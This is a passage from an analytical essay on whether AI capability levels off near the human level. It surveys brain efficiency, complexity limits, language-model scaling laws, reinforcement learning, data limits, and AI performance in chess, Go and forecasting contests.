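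A contest to check Cannell's claims also produced a counterexample. A commenter called spxtr calculated that a commercially available 100-metre coaxial cable could carry data for about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well below Cannell's supposed minimum of about 10. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who organised the contest and had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical and judged that the tile model "seems likely invalid".

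Neuroscience gives no strong reason to think the brain is near the Landauer limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, says the brain's computation is very unlikely to be anywhere near that limit, and notes that living things sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Wolpert expects some efficiency because an organ that uses so much energy has probably been under strong selection to waste less. Both could be right, since evolution may have made the brain about as efficient as cells allow but still far less efficient than physics allows.

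The critics' argument about physics seems stronger to me, but the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. Cannell's estimate of one or two orders of magnitude for ordinary chips is close to the two that Forethought expects from present technology. They disagree about whether anyone will build fundamentally better hardware.

### An efficient brain and a powerful machine

*$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* lists the claim that the brain is near the best possible trade-off for a practical 10-watt computer. But AI doesn't have to run on 10 watts. Even if Cannell is right and no computer can ever do more with a joule than a brain does, a machine could still do more total computation than a brain by using more power.

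With Rubin chips, a site the size of New Carlisle could perform about 7×10^21 operations a second with 8-bit numbers. That matches 7 million brains on Carlsmith's middle estimate of a brain's computation, or 70,000 on his highest. When memory is also counted, each copy of the brain-sized network above would use about 2 kilowatts, a hundred times as much power as a brain, so the site could run about half a million copies.

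Efficiency still affects what those copies cost. At $44 billion per gigawatt, the share of a data centre that one copy needs would cost about $100,000 to build. That is worthwhile if the copy can do a programmer's job, but probably not if it can only do simple clerical work. Cannell's argument is more relevant to how suddenly AI could improve than to how far it could eventually go. An AI that tried to improve itself within days would have only the chips it already had, so it would have to rely on better software, but over decades its owners could build more data centres.

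Seven million brains' worth of computation might make one extraordinary thinker or millions of ordinary ones, and the power supply would be the same.

### Limits on brains and machines alike

Some limits apply to anything that computes. One is the time signals take to travel, and the need to remove heat makes this delay longer. Heat has to leave through a surface, but when a solid block doubles in every dimension, its volume grows eightfold and its surface only fourfold. A brain gives off roughly 1,000 watts per square metre of its surface, by Cannell's estimate, while the graphics chips of 2021 were approaching a million. Engineers therefore have to spread chips out in thin layers with cooling between them, which makes the wires longer.

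Measurement precision also limits prediction. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the initial measurements keep doubling, so each extra day of useful forecast requires measurements several times as precise, which more computing can't supply.

*Computational complexity* describes how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, regardless of what does the work. Suppose a puzzle has n switches and the only way to solve it is to try all 2^n combinations. Each extra switch doubles the work, so a data centre with 7 million times a brain's computation could handle only about 23 more switches than the brain in the same time. If the work grew as n^3 instead, the data centre could handle about 190 times as many switches as the brain. The same increase in resources might therefore look like saturation on one problem and a huge advance on the other.

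Mathematicians have proved that some problems take exponentially growing time, such as perfect play in a version of chess on ever larger boards. For many practical problems, such as scheduling and circuit design, researchers have only conjectured that no fast method exists. A related conjecture, the *exponential time hypothesis*, held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with n true-or-false variables, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

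The refutation means that the exponent can grow more slowly than n. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a method needs 2^√n steps. With 7 million times the computation, a machine that could just manage 10,000 variables would reach about 15,000. If it tried every combination instead, the same increase would take it from 100 variables to 123. The better method would make far more difference than the extra hardware, for anyone who knew it.

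3-SAT has a fast method, meaning one whose work grows only as some fixed power of n, if and only if P equals NP, which is still an open question. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve that quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check that quickly. Most complexity theorists expect the two to differ. Even if they do, this would concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and people and machines usually manage with good answers to ordinary ones. A proof that P and NP differ would rule out fast solutions for brains and data centres equally, but it would not show that useful intelligence has a limit anywhere near the human level.

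## Experiments on artificial neural networks of different sizes

Researchers can build one artificial neural network ten times as large as another, train both in the same way and measure how much better the larger one does, which they can't do with human brains. Because researchers choose the size and keep most other things the same, these experiments give more direct evidence about the continuation claim than comparisons between species or between people do.

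### How a scaling experiment works

Most of these experiments use language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next token of a text. During training, a program compares each prediction with the token that came next, then adjusts the network's weights slightly to make that token more likely. Researchers then test the network on text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that they score the network by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token. The average of these numbers is the *loss*, or log-perplexity. A network that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of zero.

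To find a scaling law, researchers train many networks with different numbers of weights (N) on different amounts of text (D, in tokens), then fit a formula to the losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible error, which exists because a sentence can usually continue in several ways. The second term is the error from having too small a network, and the third is the error from having too little text.

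In 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues made such experiments famous with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss fell along a smooth power law as networks, data or computation grew, in some cases over seven orders of magnitude. The exponents were 0.076 for network size, 0.095 for data and 0.05 for computation. They advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on size, so that with ten times the computation, the network would be more than five times as large but trained on less than twice as much text.

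Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues overturned that advice in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 networks, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and fitted

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Their experiments suggested that a network's size and the amount of text it learns from should grow in proportion, at 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that later became a common rule. To test this, they trained a network called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training an earlier network, Gopher, which had 280 billion weights but learned from only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests despite being a quarter of the size.

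### Diminishing returns from the first step

The table applies Hoffmann's formula to networks that learn from 20 tokens per weight. In each row, the network and the text are both ten times as large as in the row above, so training takes a hundred times as much computation. The last two rows extrapolate well beyond the networks that Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

| Weights | Tokens | Computation (FLOP) | Loss | Improvement |
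|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 14 billion | 6×10^19 | 2.68 | |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 6×10^21 | 2.18 | 0.50 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6×10^23 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6×10^25 | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6×10^27 | 1.75 | 0.06 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation yields roughly half as much improvement as the previous one. Returns diminish from the start, when the networks are so small that they can barely write a coherent paragraph, and the formula has no term for human ability.

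For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues asked people to guess the next token, and people did worse than even fairly small language models. Larger networks continued to improve along the same curve, which did not bend at the human level, so human performance on this task was far below any ceiling. The task is unnatural for people, who never practise it, so we can't infer from this result how far networks could surpass us at physics.

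The exponents from the two studies look very different, and roughly match the shallow and steep curves illustrated earlier. Much of the difference comes from E, the irreducible error, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues left out of their formula. Their exponents therefore describe the whole loss, including the part that no network can remove. Between the first two rows of the table, the whole loss falls as if the exponent for computation were about 0.045, close to their 0.05, while the reducible part falls with an exponent of about 0.15. So a small exponent can mean that a task contains a lot of chance, even if the networks are still getting much better at the part they can learn.

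### Small errors and long tasks

Many jobs fail at the first mistake, so a small reduction in error can be a large gain in capability. Suppose a system gets each step right with probability p, and can't correct its mistakes. It completes t steps in a row with probability p^t, so the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

A system that is 99% reliable per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, while one that is 99.9% reliable has the same chance at about 693 steps. On a test with one-step questions, the second system would score only 0.9 percentage points higher, so a reader might conclude that progress had stalled.

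Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that short tests understate the value of scale. They are right about the tests, but each extra weight still adds less than the one before, even when performance is measured by task length. When mistakes are rare, halving the error rate doubles the length of task a system can finish. If the error rate fell as N^−0.34, a network ten times as large could handle tasks only 2.2 times as long, and tasks ten times as long would need a network about 870 times as large. However, task length has no maximum, whereas a test score can't exceed 100%.

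Irreducible error would still limit how far any system could get on some tasks. If one step in a thousand went wrong unpredictably, a system that couldn't recover from mistakes would have less than an even chance of getting beyond 693 steps.

Sinha and colleagues also tested seven models, with between 4 billion and 32 billion weights, on a task that requires little besides endurance. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All except the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

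Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, and the gains did not seem to shrink with size. Sinha and colleagues tested at most four sizes of each kind of model, too few to fit a scaling law. Running a model several times and combining its answers did not help as much as using a larger model.

The models' error rate varied, although the formula assumes it is constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns so that it contained more or fewer errors. Models made more mistakes when the record was full of their own, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models trained to reason before answering were much less affected, and they could also do more in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not do even four additions, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

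*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside two companies with the length that benchmark trends imply for the same models. The benchmark figure is 33 times the figure inside OpenAI and 41 times the figure inside Google. A system that improves on tidy tasks, such as adding up numbers, may therefore improve much less at a job where instructions are vague and nobody can easily check each step.

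### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Hoffmann's formula covers only *pretraining*, the stage in which a network learns to predict text. Developers now follow pretraining with extensive *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This has weakened the link between loss and capability.

Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the article's figures for OpenAI models, using an index that combines the results of many tests.

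| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning raised the index by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5, a larger model without that reinforcement learning, had a lower loss and gained 10 points. Comparing the models by loss alone would therefore miss the larger gain. Loss is also an average, so it can hide a fatal mistake. A model that gets one digit wrong when copying a million-digit number can have a very low loss even though the copy is wrong.

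The new method sped up progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capability index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

Whether this will continue is less clear. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company's progress was close to a straight line before and after. On this reading, large-scale reinforcement learning sped up each company's progress once, and Anthropic's later speed-up had the same cause as OpenAI's.

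Direct measurements show that reinforcement learning does saturate for a given model and set of problems. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to measure how a model's success rate changes as training continues. The rate rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling below 100%. Many details of the training method changed only how fast the model reached its ceiling, but some methods raised the ceiling, and so did starting with a larger network.

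Models can also use more computation when they answer. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, reported that accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily each time the model's thinking was multiplied by the same factor, so each extra second of thought helped less. Thinking can also substitute for training. Andy Jones's 2021 paper *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* found that programs playing the board game Hex needed only about a fifteenth of the thinking to play equally well if they had ten times the training. On small boards, the programs reached perfect play, so more training or thinking could not improve their play further.

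### The drop in loss in 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, disagrees with Kaplan about how informative a model's loss is. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI methods only harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on vast amounts of data, so developers should track how good the predictor is. To encourage this, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code.

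overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In other words, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Someone who saw only those percentages would hardly guess that the last model could do original mathematics and the first could not.

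Loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

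This rules out the idea that pretraining had saturated in 2023, but it does not establish increasing returns, because the horizontal axis is time. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training computation, which OpenAI did not publish. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of hardware at once. If so, the seven-fold acceleration mostly reflects when the company used its resources. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, and the company admits that its sample of code is small.

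Capability tests show no matching jump in 2026. Techkoll reports a possible explanation from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Models also differ in how well they use additional thinking, so improvement in this skill could have kept test scores rising while the loss was flat. Like IQ, these scores lack well-defined units. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability can therefore settle whether AI progress is accelerating or stalling. Loss has well-defined units, but it measures how well a model predicts text.

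### What the curves suggest about brains

A human brain has about 10^14 synapses, its closest equivalent to weights. By age 30, it has had about 10^9 seconds of experience. At 20 tokens per weight, a network with 10^14 weights would need 2×10^15 tokens, or about two million for every second of those 30 years. Children take in language much more slowly than that, hearing or reading fewer than about 100 million words by their early teens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens.

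Suppose, purely for illustration, that a brain followed Hoffmann's formula and that each second of experience counted as one token. Limited size would add only 0.007 to the loss, while limited data would add 1.24. Doubling the experience would reduce the loss about 150 times as much as doubling the synapses. With only one lifetime of experience to learn from, a larger brain would do little better. A digital system would then gain far more from learning from more than a lifetime of experience than from being larger than a brain.

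There are good reasons not to take these numbers literally. A second of sight, sound and touch holds much more information than a token, and if it were equivalent to two million tokens, the brain would have no shortage of data. Genes also give a newborn's brain structure that an untrained network lacks. And if extra neurons had helped so little, natural selection probably wouldn't have tripled the size of our ancestors' brains, given the energy each neuron uses.

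Brains seem to learn more from each piece of data than language models do. *Less is More* (Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is partly because brains are limited. A brain that can't store everything has to find compact descriptions, such as the general rule behind several examples, and those descriptions apply to new situations. If this is right, removing biological limits also removes a source of efficiency, and a bigger network won't necessarily learn in a better way. Brains can't remove their limits, though, while engineers can restrict part of a large machine if that helps.

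Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, uses scaling laws to estimate how long a larger brain would take to train. The optimal amount of training data grows in proportion to network size, N, so training computation grows as N². A brain twice the size would therefore need four times as much training, or 60 years if an ordinary brain takes 15. Gros adds that networks improve little for most of their training and quickly near the end, so a person with the larger brain would be behind for perhaps the first 40 or 50 years. This delay would select strongly against larger brains, although Gros accepts that other limits, such as the brain's energy use, may have mattered more.

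The figure of 60 years looks too high, because the time needed doesn't grow as fast as the computation. A brain with twice as many synapses does twice as much computation each second, since its synapses all work at once. Four times the computation would then take twice as long, or 30 years.

It is also doubtful that a larger brain would be inferior to a smaller one for a long period. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that larger networks learn more from the same amount of text. Gros and Oren Neumann found something similar in their 2022 paper, *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. A large network falls behind a small one when both get the same amount of computation, because the large one gets through less data. Two children of the same age have had the same amount of experience, so comparing them is closer to comparing networks given equal data, and the child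 with the larger brain should be ahead. Doubling the brain's size might still double the time needed to make full use of it, which would matter to an animal that could die at any age.

Neumann and Gros tested AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. On Connect Four and Pentago, playing strength grew almost in proportion to the number of weights, so a network of twice the size would win about two games in three. By that measure, returns to size barely diminished within the range they tested, but on the Elo scale each doubling would add about 120 points, so each extra weight would add less than the one before.

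Noise may give brains a more definite limit. Synapses change slightly at random even when an animal is learning nothing. In *Fundamental Bounds on Learning Performance in Neural Circuits* (2019), Dhruva Raman, Adriana Perez Rotondo and Timothy O'Leary showed that, with this kind of noise, adding connections to a network helps it learn only up to a certain size. Extra connections provide more ways to correct any error, but each one also adds its own random changes. Beyond that size, the harm from the added noise exceeds the benefit, so a larger network learns worse.

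This is stronger than diminishing returns, because adding neurons beyond the best size would reduce capability even if they needed no energy or space. A computer stores its weights almost perfectly, so this limit wouldn't apply to it. But Raman, Perez Rotondo and O'Leary's result comes from theory and simulations, and the best size depends on the task and on how noisy the synapses are. Nobody has used the result to work out the best size for a human brain.

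### Limits that networks do meet

Of the limits on biological brains, limited data is the one that digital systems escape least. In the 2024 version of *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Pablo Villalobos, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the internet holds about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people. They expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough text to train a network with 15 trillion weights, which would take about 3×10^28 FLOP. By Hoffmann's formula, even an infinitely large network trained on all this text would still have about 15% of Chinchilla's reducible error.

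Niklas Muennighoff, Alexander Rush and colleagues reported in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training a network on the same text four times is almost as good as training it once on four times as much new text. After many more passes, further training on the same text adds nothing. With four passes, the text above could be enough to train a network four times as large, using 16 times the computation.

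AlphaZero avoids the data limit because it generates its own games. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming is similar, since a computer can check the answers and a model can attempt as many problems as its owner can pay for. There is no such supply of data for judging a novel or governing a country. Capability may therefore rise far above the human level in some fields while the data limit holds it back in others.

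Rising costs would also stop growth at some point. With the hardware and prices in the previous section, the run in the last row of the first table would cost about $180 million if no chip sat idle. A run 100 times larger would cost about $18 billion and reduce the loss by another 0.03. Whether that is worth the money depends on what the model could do with the lower loss, which can't be calculated from the formula.

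Hoffmann's fitted values may also be wrong. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues reconstructed Hoffmann's data for *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* and got a different fit. They estimated irreducible error at 1.82 instead of 1.69, and the exponents for size and data at 0.35 and 0.37. These values reduce Chinchilla's reducible error from about 0.25 to 0.16, which removes more than a third of the apparent room for improvement. Returns diminish from the start under both fits. The new values are probably the better guide, because Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found that Hoffmann's published values fit the reconstructed data poorly.

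*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Ethan Caballero, Kshitij Gupta and colleagues, 2022) collects many examples of curves in which error falls at one rate and then at another. For instance, models can do very badly at arithmetic over a wide range of sizes and then improve quickly as they get larger. If all the measurements come from before such a change, no formula fitted to them can reliably predict it.

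Larger networks can even perform worse, as Neumann and Gros found for some games in their 2024 paper *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*. Positions from the end of these games made up an unusually large share of the training data. Larger networks seemed to learn these positions at the expense of early ones, which mattered more for winning. This problem came from the mix of data, so a developer who noticed it could try to fix it. But smooth improvement with size on one task is weak evidence that another task will show the same trend, and none of these breaks in the trend has any obvious connection with human ability.

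### Better algorithms

A scaling law describes networks that all use the same method, but the methods have also been improving. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues placed many models and tests on a single scale. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given score falls about sixfold a year, twice the rate that Genewein and colleagues assume. At sixfold a year, better algorithms alone would provide the equivalent of a hundredfold increase in computation in about two and a half years, enough to move down one row of the first table.

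Kaplan gives algorithms even more credit, writing that they have dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable models available at the time, with less than 10^26 FLOP. With Rubin chips running at their peak rate, a data centre the size of New Carlisle could do that much computation in about four hours.

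Much of the recent improvement therefore came from finding better ways to use computation, not just from making networks bigger. A limit on size, like the one the skull places on the brain, would not have prevented those gains. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which ideas work.

Scale and algorithms are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements do little or nothing for a small network and become more valuable as training computation grows. In a hypothetical example, a design saves only 10% of the computation in a run of 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient.

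Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues found a real case of this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They attributed most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 to the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, which most language models now use. The transformer's advantage grew with scale because its loss fell more steeply as computation increased. Researchers who tested only small networks would have underestimated that advantage. If they had extrapolated the LSTM's curve, they would have expected large networks to be far less capable than they turned out to be.

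## What happened where AI reached human performance

Language models kept improving at predicting text without slowing down as they passed people, but predicting the next token is not a job people do. AI has also caught up with the best people in fields where human skill takes years of training. If capability levels off near the human level, progress in those fields should have stalled soon afterwards.

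Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect something like this in many fields. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that biology does not constrain human ability. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. They count AI among those tools, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with it.

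This is a fair objection to comparing a data centre with an unaided brain. But a person with an AI system can always do at least as well as the system by copying its answers, and in chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, the person can hardly improve on them. The pair's ability then depends on the machine's, so we still need to know whether machines keep getting better as they become more powerful.

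Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities in general will probably keep increasing. They think machines beat us so badly at chess because of their speed, which matters in few other tasks. They argue that in many of those other tasks, chance causes most of the remaining error, and people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that it will not do meaningfully better than people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

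The blogger Scott Alexander, replying in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), agrees that some error is irreducible but sees "no reason to place this at the human level". The best player in a village loses to the best in a city, who loses to the best in the world. In 1980, someone might have taken professional pundits to be the limit of forecasting. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified *superforecasters*, a small group who did better, and the forecasting website Metaculus later found ways to weight and combine many people's forecasts that beat the individual forecasters. Alexander grants that forecasting may have little room left to improve. But evolution did not select people for forecasting contests, so it would be surprising if they had reached the best possible score.

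In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that evolution is irrelevant because they don't think biology sets the level of human ability. They also don't regard irreducible error as fixed, since better polling makes elections easier to predict. They claim that forecasting needs much less computation than chess, so a trained team with simple tools can get almost everything out of the existing data.

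We can separate these two sources of improvement with a little arithmetic. Suppose that, on all the available evidence, an event has a probability p of happening, and a forecaster gives it a probability f. The *Brier score* is the square of the difference between f and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the average score will be

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

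The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the error the forecaster adds. If p is 70%, the irreducible error is 0.21, and a forecaster who says 80% adds only 0.01. New evidence can make more difference. If another poll is equally likely to raise the probability to 90% or lower it to 50%, reading it reduces the irreducible error to 0.17 on average. So better reasoning may bring little benefit when the evidence stays the same, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but a system that finds more evidence lowers the irreducible error.

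### Chess, checkers and Go

Chess programs reached the level of the best people in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue narrowly beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. They have become much stronger since then. The highest Elo rating any person has achieved is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, while the best programs have ratings above 3,600 on the lists that compare computers. With a gap that large, Carlsen would score fewer than two points in 100 games, though this comparison is rough because people and programs have separate rating lists and seldom play each other.

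By an old rule of thumb, a chess program gains 50 to 70 Elo points each time its speed doubles. The gain can't stay that large forever, because no program can do better than perfect play. In *Self-Play, Deep Search and Diminishing Returns* (2001), Ernst Heinz found that each further move of lookahead helped a program less than the one before. In Andy Jones's experiments with Hex, described earlier, playing strength rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training computation, or about 150 per doubling, and stopped rising when the programs reached perfect play. Each one-step increase in board width multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven.

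In chess, the growing number of draws suggests that programs are approaching the same ceiling. For their 2020 paper *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Nenad Tomašev, Ulrich Paquet and colleagues had AlphaZero play itself. About 88% of games were drawn when it had one second per move, and about 98% when it had a minute. If a new version drew with the old one just as often and won every other game, it would score 56% at the lower draw rate, a lead of 42 Elo points, but only 51% at the higher rate, a lead of 7 points. Organisers of computer tournaments therefore start many games from lopsided positions, in which the better program can still win. An improvement that barely shows from the normal starting position may be obvious in these games.

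Checkers programs have reached the limit of how well the game can be played. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and their program, Chinook, can no longer lose. Human players had come close to that limit, and Marion Tinsley, the greatest of them, lost fewer than ten games in over 40 years.

Go can be played far better than the best people play it. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in March 2016. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver, Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues rated that version at 3,739 Elo and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, at 5,185. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the earlier version.

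Even programs that play far above the human level on average can be far from perfect, because they can make serious mistakes in unusual positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes a program trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The trained program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned its strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a superhuman Go program.

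The best human players came close to perfection in checkers, but fell hundreds of rating points short of today's programs in chess and probably even further short in Go. They all had human brains, so the difference must come mostly from the games, which vary in how much there is to work out.

AlphaGo Zero also lets us test how much of the machine's lead comes from speed. Without any lookahead, its network had a rating of 3,055, close to that of the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion. Lookahead added more than 2,000 points, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation. But the network had learned to judge positions by playing 29 million games against itself, which would take a person almost 8,000 years at ten games a day. Speed can therefore give a machine better judgement as well as faster calculation, at least where it can practise without waiting for the outside world.

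Go players have learned from AI. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional players over 71 years. The quality of their moves had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that tools can raise human ability, but Go programs still play far better than the people who learned from them.

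### Forecasting

AI caught up with expert forecasters much more recently. Since 2024, Metaculus has compared a team of ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, with a team of the ten best bots. When a yes-or-no question resolves as yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column of the table converts each score into probabilities.

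| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the correct outcome if the Pros gave it 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The Pros were well ahead of the bots in mid-2025, and the bots showed no clear sign of catching up. By spring 2026, the gap had almost closed. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had an hour and a half.

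The summer gap of 0.26 points is much too small to show which team is better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for it, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way. Four of the ten Pros still ranked above every individual bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the bots and the Pros may have reached a shared ceiling, in which case they should stay roughly level as the bots improve. Or the bots may have been in the process of overtaking the Pros and happened to be level with them in the summer of 2026.

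Other contests also suggest that bots may be moving ahead. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal competition open to people and machines. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. AI systems took the top two places in the summer Cup, AFP reported that October in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won before. But a Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal, and when many bots enter, one of them is likely to do well by chance.

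The typical bot forecasts less well. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own simple bots would have placed 33rd among the 54 people who answered more than three quarters of the questions in the spring Cup.

Bots also still have obvious room to improve. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning they did, and the bot that reasoned more scored higher in every pair. De Neufville (2026) points out in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots can't read some web pages that people can, and sometimes make mistakes with probability. Correcting these faults should make them more accurate. De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has an interest in the success of AI forecasting, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

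He also says that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, an advantage that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument leaves out. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. Most human forecasters would not have had time for this. Speed therefore matters in forecasting too, because it lets a system collect more of the evidence that the irreducible error depends on. However, top human forecasters now use AI for research as well, so a tie between people and bots may partly reflect both groups' use of similar AI.

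The evidence for a shared ceiling comes mainly from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026, the institute announced that AI models had probably matched superforecasters on the benchmark (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). On some questions, forecasters see the current price in a prediction market, which serves as a collective forecast by everyone who has bet on the outcome. *The Copier Line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably did better. If a system can match the experts by copying the market price, parity is little evidence of how well it reasons.

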